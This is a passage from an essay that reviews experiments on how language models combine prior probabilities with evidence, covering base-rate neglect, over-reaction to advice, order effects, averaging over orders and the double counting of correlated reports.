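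As in the original experiment, the posterior odds should differ between the two versions by the same factor for any description. Here the prior odds are 3 and 1/3, so the factor is 9. In Grether's equation the posterior odds differ by 9 to the power *a*, which gives

*a* = log(ratio of posterior odds) / log 9

The table applies this formula to Li and Rui's results. The last row uses their averages for people, who saw pools of 70 and 30, so the factor there is 5.44 instead of 9.

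| | Bland description | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With a stereotyped description, most of the models neglected the base rate far more than people did. Four of the six appeared to answer perfectly when the description was bland, but a model can do that by repeating the 75% or 25% in the prompt. Most of them would therefore have received full marks on a benchmark made up only of bland descriptions. The models seem to have answered from either the base rate or the description, without combining them, and no single value of *a* describes a model that does this.

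When Li and Rui changed one word of the prompt, asking the models to "compute" the probability instead of "indicate" it, the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step and the bias disappeared. General advice seems less useful. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three 2024 models without a reasoning mode (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) with prompts meant to reduce bias. Accuracy on questions about judgment fell by about 4 points. Those questions mix base-rate neglect with other errors, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, so the result is only weak evidence about base-rate neglect itself.

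### Base rates that the model has to recall

Most real questions come without a base rate. In another of Li and Rui's tests, five models of the same generation read a description of a graduate student called Adam and estimated how likely he was to be taking each of three subjects. The description fitted agricultural and veterinary science, which was several times less probable beforehand than business or computer science. The models' probabilities closely followed how similar Adam seemed to students of each subject, and were higher for the rarer subjects.

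A revealing enough description could justify that. Li and Rui argue that this one wasn't revealing enough, because the likelihoods the models gave separately implied a likelihood ratio near 1. Their argument relies on those stated likelihoods, and models don't always judge evidence in line with the likelihoods they state, so Jason's case is stronger.

Telling GPT-4o to use Bayes' rule was not enough here. Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit prompts, and only the last made the model calculate. Even then it used the wrong base rate. GPT-4o estimated the share of students in Adam's field at 2% to 4% when asked separately, but used 10% to 30% in the calculation. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 3% gives a posterior of 11%, while a prior of 20% gives 50%, so the answer can be far off even when the arithmetic is correct.

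*AutoDiscovery* bases its reported fall to 51% on a single check with GPT-4o, described in an appendix dated February 2026. Before seeing any evidence, the model gave a 96% probability to the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The researchers then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against. If the facts on the two sides are equally strong, their likelihood ratios cancel and the probability should stay at 96%. The model answered 51%, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.01.

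The 74% from explicit updating is therefore also too low. The program samples the model's verdict many times without the evidence and many times with it, then pools the counts of "true" and "false". With equally many samples on each side, the result lands near the midpoint between 96% and 51%. To update the probability of a single hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies, whereas pooling averages. Pooling would make sense for estimating a coin's bias from two sets of flips. GPT-4o's error is about twice as large when measured against 96% as when measured against 74%. The 96% is open to dispute, because someone who expects nearly all the facts to favour a true hypothesis could reasonably count an even split against it. These results cover one hypothesis and one 2024 model, so we can't tell from them how common the error is.

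Vitali and Banaji replicated a 2019 experiment by Cao and colleagues by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a task about doctors and nurses. The models' answers were nearly Bayesian, but the task can hardly detect base-rate neglect, because the models gave nurses a 0% likelihood of performing surgery, which makes the prior irrelevant. Cao and colleagues had also asked people about performing CPR and giving a sponge bath. The prior would matter more in those versions, because both doctors and nurses can do these things, but Vitali and Banaji repeated only the surgery version. In a separate task, the two models condemned a hypothetical person more strongly than people had for relying on the same base rates. The weight given to a base rate may therefore depend on whether it concerns a social group, though the surgery task can't test that.

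### Probabilities before and after a medical test

Doctors make this kind of judgment whenever they order a test, and the true likelihood ratios are often known. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman et al., 2023) compared 553 clinicians with GPT-4, a model without a reasoning mode. GPT-4 answered each of five cases 100 times. The table gives the median estimates for pneumonia and the likelihood ratios they imply.

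| | GPT-4 | Clinicians | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 72% | 80% | 25–42% |
| After a positive result | 95% | 95% | 46–65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 50% | 10–19% |
| Implied ratio, positive result | 7.4 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Implied ratio, negative result | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

If *a* is 1, GPT-4's *b* is about 2 for either result, which means it over-reacted to the evidence. The clinicians also over-reacted, but less. In all five cases, however, GPT-4's estimates after a negative result had a smaller average error than the clinicians'. For pneumonia, over-reacting helped because GPT-4's initial estimate of 72% was much too high. A coherent update after a negative result would have lowered it only to 46%, which is further from the reference range than the 25% GPT-4 gave. Rodman and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's general advantage to its answers varying less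 than the clinicians'.

A study that scores only the final estimates would thus miss the over-reaction, or even score it favorably. It also matters how a study obtains the model's prior. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states in its subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the medical term for the prior.

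### Advice that agrees and advice that disagrees

The most carefully controlled experiment on the size of updates is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025). The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, which answered in a fixed format without reasoning. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it which latitude another language model had picked and how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed with Gemma. In other runs, the adviser's answer was blank. Gemma's first answer either stayed in the conversation or was replaced with "xx".

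The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, which they rescaled to match the model's accuracy. They then calculated how much the advice should have changed that confidence. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The odds on Gemma's first answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. If the adviser agrees, the odds should rise to 9.33, a probability of 90%.

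With the first answer hidden, Gemma's average reaction, measured in percentage points, was 2.58 times the correct size when the adviser disagreed and about 1.1 times when it agreed. In the example, these ratios would take Gemma from 80% to 37% after disagreement and to 91% after agreement. In log-odds, the reactions were 2.3 and 1.1 times the correct size, so the difference isn't caused by the choice of scale.

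If an adviser with accuracy *q* disagrees with a forecaster's choice, the forecaster should switch only if their confidence in that choice is below *q*. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time. At that confidence, the advice exactly cancels the prior, so the prior odds equal the likelihood ratio that Gemma in effect gave the advice.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Switched below | Correct ratio | Ratio in effect |
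|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 92% | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 2.3 | 24 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no information here, and the prompt pointed out that 50% is chance. A low *a* would have pulled Gemma's confidence towards 50% but not past it, so Gemma must have treated the disagreement itself as evidence. It may in effect have treated the adviser as more accurate than stated, since other models' answers are usually better than chance, but then agreement would also have had a larger effect than it did. The second question alone doesn't explain the shift either, because Gemma's average confidence barely changed when the adviser's answer was blank.

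Leaving the first answer visible raised Gemma's confidence in it by 21 percentage points, although a model's own answer is not new evidence about a city. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers in 39% of cases if its first answer was visible, compared with 85% if it was hidden. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers presented as its own in an easier task.

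GPT-4o (2024) also favoured a visible answer and overreacted to disagreement. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, favoured a visible answer too, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence, so they couldn't tell whether its updates were too large.

Evidence can also arrive as a passage of text with no stated accuracy. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, without a reasoning mode, on questions accompanied by several kinds of passage. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 92.5% with no passage, 98.6% with a correct and relevant one, and 86.1% with one that belonged to a different question. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence about the answer, so a low *a* predicts this fall from 92.5% towards 50%.

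The averages are harder to interpret for false passages, because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. On mathematics problems, false solutions raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%, but these averages don't show how often the model changed its answer.

### Over-reaction in the search for better molecules

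These experiments involve one item or one batch of evidence, but in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed models through ten rounds of simulated laboratory work. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, all from late 2025 or 2026. In a typical task, the models looked for the solvent, temperature and other conditions that give a chemical reaction its highest yield. In each round, the models chose a few experiments and received the results from a table of real measurements.

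Nobody knows the correct posterior in such a search, so the group used two measures that don't require it. *Excess movement* compares how much beliefs change with how much uncertainty disappears. It takes uncertainty to be 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is zero when one option has 100%. Because a coherent forecaster's next probability equals the current one on average,

expected (next *p*)² − *p*² = expected (next *p* − *p*)²

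The left side, added up over the options, is the expected fall in uncertainty, and the right side is the expected movement, so the two should match. A forecaster who keeps revising their probabilities without becoming more certain has moved them too much.

The other measure, the Martingale score, is the slope of a line fitted to predict each revision from the belief before it. The slope is zero for a coherent forecaster. It is negative if high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise, which Akke and colleagues count as over-reaction. A positive slope means beliefs become more entrenched.

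Here is excess movement for the factory from the start, when a forecaster at 20% waits for the first analyst's prediction:

| Forecaster | *a* | *b* | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 1 | 1 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Conservative | 1 | 1/2 | 0.009 | 0.018 | −0.009 |
| Over-reacting | 1 | 2 | 0.164 | 0.121 | +0.043 |
| Partly neglecting the base rate | 1/2 | 1 | 0.090 | −0.045 | +0.134 |

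Base-rate neglect produces more excess movement here than over-reaction does, so a positive result can't say which of the two is to blame.

To apply the measures to the models' beliefs, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read each reasoning text and estimate the probability that the tested model assigned to each option being in the best combination. As a check, they also inferred beliefs from the experiments that the models chose, and the two sets of estimates mostly agreed.

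Noisy readings of a forecaster's beliefs can make it appear to over-react even when it is coherent. Suppose a belief stays at 50%, but the judge reads it as 60% in one round and 50% in the next. The belief then appears to have been high and fallen back. Akke and colleagues corrected both measures for this noise and tested them on a simulated Bayesian agent with noisy readings. The uncorrected measures wrongly showed over-reaction, while the corrected ones were near zero.

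After the correction, all five models still over-reacted on all six datasets where the group measured beliefs. The amount of chemistry in the prompt made little difference, even though one version used the real names of the chemicals and another replaced them with cars, animals and trees. Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first round as in later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the first results overwrote most of the prior, which in Grether's terms would be a low *a* rather than a high *b*.

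The main weakness is the judge, because the correction handles errors that average out but not consistent exaggeration, which would inflate every movement. When the group compared the probabilities with the options that did best, the probabilities were overconfident, and the exaggeration probably came from both the models and the judge. The beliefs inferred from actions don't have this problem, but they depend on the models' strategy as well as their expectations. I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

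### When models under-react and when they over-react

Neither numbers in the prompt nor reasoning prevents over-reaction by itself. Gemma was given the adviser's exact accuracy and still reacted to disagreement more than twice as strongly as it should have. Akke and colleagues found over-reaction with reasoning on, but they measured beliefs only in those runs, so they can't say whether the beliefs would have been worse without reasoning. The newer models that matched the Bayesian answer in ProteinWorld had both a full set of numbers and the chance to calculate with them. Instructing a model to be Bayesian is a poor substitute for those two conditions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports a simulated trial in which models departed from Bayes' rule even when instructed to follow it.

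Kumaran and colleagues varied only whether Gemma could see its first answer. After advice that contradicted this answer, Gemma's confidence in it was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. The same model given the same advice can therefore appear to over-react or under-react, depending on whether it sees its earlier position. This effect may also explain why models in the simulated trial discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds, if their earlier verdicts acted like Gemma's visible answer.

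A broader version of this explanation is that models rely on information in the prompt at the expense of what they have to recall. This fits the results for GPT-4o, which neglected its own estimate of 96%, and for the models that replaced their expectations with the first laboratory results. It also fits the urn experiments, where the prompt stated the prior. It doesn't fit the Jason experiment, where the prompt gave the numbers of professors but the models ignored them once the description was vivid enough.

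The source of the evidence seems to matter less. Models over-reacted to disagreement from another model and also to laboratory results, which don't come from any particular person. Deference to users may make over-reaction worse, but models also over-react without it.

Later training could be part of the cause. Imran and colleagues found small updates in models that had only learned to predict text, whereas the over-reacting models had all had further training. Li and Rui conjecture that base-rate neglect comes from a common form of this training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Each pair counts once, however common that kind of case is, so in their view the training rewards attention to distinguishing features but not to frequency. Testing this would require giving the same task to a model before and after such training,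 since the studies of small and large updates also differ in almost every other way.

Research on people suggests another candidate, the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. They argue that people have only a vague sense of how informative a signal is, so they treat every signal as closer to average than it is. Suppose someone places each likelihood ratio halfway, on a log scale, between its true value and a typical value of 3. They would then treat a ratio of 1.2 as 1.9 and a ratio of 20 as 7.7. This would reconcile Edwards's poker-chip experiments, where the evidence was strong and people moved too little, with experiments in which people moved too much.

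Language models show at least half of this pattern. According to Akke and colleagues, a 2026 study by Bini and others found that models over-reacted to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. Gemma's changes of mind fit this finding. The ratios in the table above imply a *b* of about 6 for an adviser who is right 60% of the time and about 4 for one who is right 70% of the time, and even a worthless adviser had some influence. But the strength of the evidence can't be the whole explanation, because agreement and disagreement from the same adviser are equally strong evidence, and Gemma gave nearly the correct weight to agreement.

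## Experiments that change only the order of the evidence

An experimenter can give a model the same items of evidence in two orders and compare the final probabilities. If the order carries no information, any difference is an error. The test requires neither a known posterior nor the model's own likelihoods, so it works on trial testimony and laboratory results as well as on urn problems. However, it can't show which of the two answers is closer to the truth, and a model that ignores the evidence will pass.

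A forecaster may give too much weight to early items, which psychologists call *primacy*, or to late items, which they call *recency*. Weak evidence can also *dilute* strong evidence. Suppose two analysts have predicted that a factory will close, and the forecaster then hears a rumour that is only 1.2 times as likely if the factory will close as if it won't. The probability of closure should rise from 69% to 73%. Now take a forecaster who, after each report, moves halfway from the current forecast to the probability that the report alone would justify starting from even odds. This forecaster is at 61% after the two analysts, and the rumour lowers the forecast to 58% even though it is evidence for closure. If the rumour comes first, the same forecaster ends at 66%. So when dilution occurs with recency, the forecast is lower if the weak item comes last. If a forecast is higher when the strong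 items come first, the forecaster is probably giving too much weight to early items.

### One item at four positions

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge biological hypotheses, for example that a certain cancer drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The evidence was short summaries of real experiments, such as tests of the same drug on other cells. To test the effect of order, the group put one highly relevant, supportive result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten, and kept the other nine results, all neutral, in the same order. The models saw the whole list at once and gave a single probability, so they had no earlier answer to stick to.

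The group measured the effect in *decibans*, a unit of evidence that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The number of decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibans, a ratio of 2 is about 3, and one analyst's prediction that the factory will close is 4.8. One deciban multiplies the odds by 1.26, which raises a probability of 50% to 56%.

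The models included Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025), GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) and Claude Opus 5 (2026). Igoe and colleagues also trained three versions of Qwen3 on questions of this kind and named them Ibis0. One reasons before it answers, one states a probability immediately, and the third, the "classifier", outputs a number directly instead of writing text. The table shows how much higher each model's log-odds were when the supportive result came first than when it came later, averaged over the three later positions.

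| Model | Written reasoning | Difference (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | No | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3 | No | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

The Ibis0 classifier, both modes of Qwen3 and Ibis0 without reasoning changed their probabilities more when the item came first. The largest of these effects is only as large as a change from 50% to 56%. Claude Opus 5 and Ibis0 with reasoning gave slightly more weight to later positions.

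A written reasoning trace lowered the figure by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero, so most of the evidence for this finding comes from Ibis0. In Ibis0, reasoning turned a slight primacy effect into a slightly larger recency effect.

Averages like these can hide large effects in opposite directions. Each average covers 768 cases, and the widths of the intervals imply a standard deviation between cases of about 7 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, 1.3 with reasoning, and nearly 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shift of 4 decibans takes a forecast from 50% to 72%. Some of this spread is probably random variation between runs, and a few extreme answers could account for much of it. Still, order may have changed GPT-5.6 Sol's individual answers even though its average is nearly zero. Reasoning seems to have reduced the variation in Qwen3's results far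 more than it changed their average.

An experiment can also miss an order effect because of the positions it compares. Without reasoning, Ibis0 gave the item about as much extra weight in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown little or no difference.

### Strong evidence first or last

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* describes an experiment based on records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In one trial, George Gowens is accused of robbing Ann Griffiths of a one-pound banknote. The evidence includes her testimony that he tore the note from her hand and her statement, under questioning, that she was not drunk. A language model acts as the court, receiving a third of the evidence in each of three rounds and convicting or acquitting after each round. The items most favourable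 to conviction come first in one condition, and the order is reversed in the other.

The study tested four models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two from 2024 (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B). It did not compare runs with and without reasoning. Both large and small models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, conviction rates fell sharply, even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule.

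Only the third round tests order invariance. After the first round, GPT-5 with Bayesian instructions convicted in 87% of trials when it had seen the strongest evidence and 22% when it had seen the weakest, a difference the evidence itself could explain. The later fall in conviction rates isn't necessarily an error either, because the items least favourable to conviction may include some that help the defendant. If those items instead point weakly to guilt, the fall is a dilution error.

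A gap in conviction rates that remains after the court has heard all the evidence is a true order effect. The paper attributes the gap to primacy, which fits its direction, since dilution with recency would have made convictions rarer when the weak items came last. The paper also describes the models as partly invariant to order, so the gap presumably narrows as evidence accumulates. The size of the gap is a poor measure of how far the probabilities moved, because a small change near the threshold for conviction can reverse the verdict.

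The benchmark by Malberg and colleagues includes a test labelled "conservatism" that measures an order effect. It presents three items in favour of option A and then three in favour of option B. GPT-4o (2024), which reasoned in prose before choosing, scored 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Conservatism in Edwards's sense can't produce a preference here, because three equally strong items on each side cancel even if each gets only half its proper weight. A preference for A would be a primacy effect, meaning that the first three items counted for more.

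### Predicting a curve from a few points

Engineers who can run only a few tests of a design often use a *surrogate model*, which quickly predicts the results they haven't measured. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) used language models, including GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5.4 (2026), as surrogates. The models were given a few points on an unknown curve and predicted its height elsewhere, without writing out their reasoning.

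For comparison, Lei and Cooper used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. It calculates a prediction and a margin of error from all the points as a set, so it ended in the same state whatever order they came in. The language models could end with different results after seeing the same points in a different order.

The order of the points also affected how the language models' confidence changed as they arrived. Confidence, measured by the average probability of the tokens in the models' answers, fell and then recovered. It reached its lowest level early when the most informative points came first. When the least informative came first, the models stayed confident for longer while hardly correcting their predictions. The Gaussian process grew more confident with each point.

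A coherent forecaster can temporarily lose confidence. The factory forecaster is less certain at 43% than at 20%, and someone who expects a straight line should become less sure after seeing a point far from it. The Gaussian process doesn't lose confidence this way because its assumptions about the curve are fixed in advance. The evidence of incoherence is therefore the difference in the final results. Lei and Cooper show that this difference exists, but not that it is usually large.

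### Averaging over orders

If the order of the evidence affects an answer, one remedy is to ask the question several times with the evidence in different orders and average the probabilities. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, measured the effects of both order and averaging on 3,059 questions with two possible answers. Each question came with 3 to 60 short passages, some relevant and some distracting. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, answered every question with the passages in 16 different orders. The researchers read the probabilities from the answer tokens, with no reasoning step.

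The variation in the answers grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. The group also tested larger models. Their fitted slopes imply that going from 3 passages to 60 increased the average distance between a single answer and the mean over all orders by 1.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 2.5 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The published slopes for the two small models are far steeper but hard to interpret. The one for Qwen2-7B would imply an increase of 113 points, but the average distance of a probability from its mean can't exceed 50.

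Larger models may look steady partly because they are very confident in their answers. The increase for Llama 3.3 70B was still about 0.7 in log-odds, which would move a forecast of 50% to 67% but change a forecast of 99% by no more than a point.

Averaging a model's probabilities over orders can't give a worse log loss than single orders give on average, for the reason given in the theory of models that are Bayesian "in expectation". Chlon and colleagues measured the gain from averaging over 16 orders. They scored the answer that the model had preferred in the original order, whether or not it was right, so the gain measures how well the model agrees with itself, not how accurate it is. Averaging lowered the log loss by 0.15 bits for Qwen2-7B and 0.014 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. The geometric mean probability of the scored answer rose from 69% to 77% for Qwen and from 74.6% to 75.3% for Llama.

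Averaging over orders seems to help much less when answers are scored for accuracy. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and shuffled the eight worked examples in the prompt. The model, again without reasoning, got 69.9% right with a typical single order and 70.1% right after averaging over 16 orders, a difference well within chance. Of the 359 questions it got wrong after averaging, it got 319 wrong in every order.

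Averaging the forecasts from different orders can't remove an error made in every order. A forecaster who gives the prior half its proper weight at every step ends at 49%, 70% or 79% for the factory, depending on whether the dissenting analyst comes last, in the middle or first. These forecasts average 66%, but the correct answer is 53%.

The number of model calls rises in proportion to the number of orders. The main experiment took 97,888 calls to test 16 orders of each question on two models. Ten items have 3.6 million possible orders, too many to try, but fewer than 16 may be enough. In a smaller test with a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, averaging over three orders gave about 95% of the improvement in log loss that twelve orders gave. But a model that reasons must write a new reasoning trace for every order, so even three orders roughly triple the computation.

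Averaging across orders is also a mistake when the order carries information. Chlon and colleagues showed why by changing the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that the model could no longer tell which example came first. In a prediction task where order didn't matter, this cut the variance across orders to about a twentieth of its original value. But in a task where the first example had a special meaning, it lowered the typical probability of the right answer from 88% to 52%. Order also matters in a series of opinion polls, because the latest poll should usually count for more than the first.

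### One item at a time or a summary

A coherent forecaster who receives a new signal reaches the same probability whether their starting probability came from earlier signals or was given to them as a prior. Sarnoff tested this in people by matching two tasks. For example, if a participant reaches 70% after a few signals and then receives another, a separate task gives the same participant a prior of 70% and that same last signal.

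Judgments formed one signal at a time were more extreme by as much as 15 percentage points, roughly the effect of an extra signal. This was true even of the majority who showed no order effect. They reacted more to a signal that agreed with the sequence, and less to one that conflicted with it, than they did when answering from a stated prior.

Sarnoff explains this by proposing that people look at the sequence as a whole. Two signals for a state and one against it should count the same as one signal for it, because the conflicting pair cancels. Yet participants gave answers 4 to 10 points higher when they had seen more signals with the same balance for and against, even after Sarnoff allowed for differences in their starting probabilities. An order test would not detect this error, because a person can ignore the order of the signals and still end up too confident.

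Igoe and colleagues showed each model a supporting result, an opposing result, and then both together, starting each time from the same hypothesis with no evidence. If the supporting result alone adds 6 decibans and the opposing one alone subtracts 4, the pair should add 2. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers so that order effects would cancel.

Without reasoning, Qwen3 missed the expected sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost 6 in the odds. With reasoning, it missed by 2.9, so reasoning helped it much more clearly here than in the position test. Claude Opus 5 missed by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3, both with reasoning. Both versions of Ibis0 that answer in text missed by just under 1. The classifier missed by 4.2 even though it made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study, so a model can forecast well overall while combining two items badly.

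Part of the gap may reflect good judgment, because adding the weights is correct only if the two results are independent given the truth. Igoe and colleagues made each opposing result by reversing the direction of the supporting one and keeping the other details the same, so the two look like the same experiment coming out both ways. A careful scientist might suspect a mistake in the data and discount both results.

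This comparison also differs from Sarnoff's, because the models never updated from a probability they had reached themselves. Two experiments described earlier come closer to that. Gemma 3 12B's own visible answer affected it as if the answer were evidence, and Qwen 2.5 3B judged a coin more accurately when it received the flips in batches of ten than when it received them one at a time or all 100 at once. Neither experiment compared a model's own posterior with the same number supplied as a prior. To do that, an experimenter could let a model reach 70% through its own updates in one chat, state 70% as the prior in a new chat, and then give it the same next piece of evidence in both.

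## Experiments that repeat evidence or draw it from one source

A coherent forecaster ignores an exact copy of a report and gives less than full weight to a partly dependent report. The weight depends on how closely the errors in the reports are related.

### How much a second report is worth

Suppose several people estimate a company's revenue from the same memo. Each estimate has an error that is partly shared, because the memo itself is a little wrong, and partly the reader's own. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, and set the variance of a single error to 1. The shared part then has variance *r* and the reader's own part has variance 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* estimates divides the readers' own part by *k* but does nothing to the shared part:

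variance of the average error = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

With *n* independent estimates, the variance would be 1/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that *k* correlated ones are worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | Three reports are worth | Ten reports are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 10.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |
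| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Correlation here refers to the reporters' errors rather than their reports. Two accurate reporters agree because both are right, which is no reason to discount either of them.

If the three predictions that the factory will close count as 1.5 independent ones, they multiply the odds of closure by 3 to the power 1.5, or 5.2. The probability of closure rises from 20% to about 57%, compared with 43% for three copies of one prediction and 87% for three independent ones. This is an approximation, because the analysts give yes-or-no predictions. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that the formula is exact when the errors follow bell curves with the same variance and the same correlation.

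The formula needs a value for *r*, which the text of the reports doesn't supply. Bara proves this with two reports that are each right 70% of the time and both say yes to a question with even odds. The correct probability is 70% if the second report is a copy of the first and 84.5% if the two are independent. The reports read the same in both cases, so any single answer must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. Someone who considers copying and independence equally likely should answer 75%. A test of double counting is therefore fair only if the prompt gives some indication of where the reports came from.

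Bara also measured how much independent information a language model produces when it reads the same document many times. A small "Haiku-class" model read short memos about fictional companies, estimated each company's revenue, and gave a rationale for every estimate. Bara then combined the estimates with a formula that treats them as independent, and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, the range contained it only 26% of the time, because the range was far too narrow. The same formula worked well when 16 estimates came from 16 different memos.

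Correcting for the shared memo solved most but not all of the problem, because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time. The correlation between its misreadings was about 0.72. Together with the memos' own errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.81 between two estimates, so 32 readings by one model gave about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. A model's agreement with itself when asked the same question repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

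### Two sources with three reports each

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tests whether models discount correlated reports by the right amount, using problems in which that amount can be calculated exactly. Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%, and two independent sources that make three reports each. A source has some chance of getting the fact wrong, and each report has some chance of reversing what its source found. The researchers adjusted these two chances to keep every report 65% reliable while setting the correlation between reports from the same source at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.

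At a correlation of 0.3, a source is right 74.9% of the time, and each report reverses the source's answer 19.9% of the time. The chance that all three reports say yes is 38.7% if the fact is true and 13.5% if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.05 and 0.62, so three agreeing reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones. Starting from even odds, they justify a probability of 74%, compared with 65% for one report and 86% for three independent reports.

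The same calculation gives 3.00, 1.27 and 1.00 at correlations of 0, 0.6 and 1. The general formula gives slightly high values here, 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6. If a source's three reports split two to one, they are together worth exactly one report at every correlation below 1, so dependence matters only when a source's reports agree.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these problems to four models from 2026, and stated the prior, both chances of error, the correlation and the origin of every report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned at a low setting before answering, each came within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact posterior in all but one or two problems. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every correlation. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, often answered with the prior unchanged.

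Haiku's weights help to separate over-reaction from double counting, which can look alike in a single answer. When the reports were independent, Haiku gave three agreeing reports 30% too much weight, which double counting can't explain. When the reports had a correlation of 0.6, the excess was 71%. Haiku therefore seems to have both over-reacted to reports in general and discounted them too little when they shared a source.

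### When counting each source once makes answers worse

Developers often try to prevent double counting by instructing a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version of this instruction that told models to use only each source's earliest report. The table shows root-mean-square errors relative to the exact posterior, in percentage points.

| Correlation | Three agreeing reports are worth | Haiku's weight on them | Haiku's error, no instruction | Haiku's error, with instruction | Opus's and Sol's error, with instruction |
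|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 18 | 3 | 0 |

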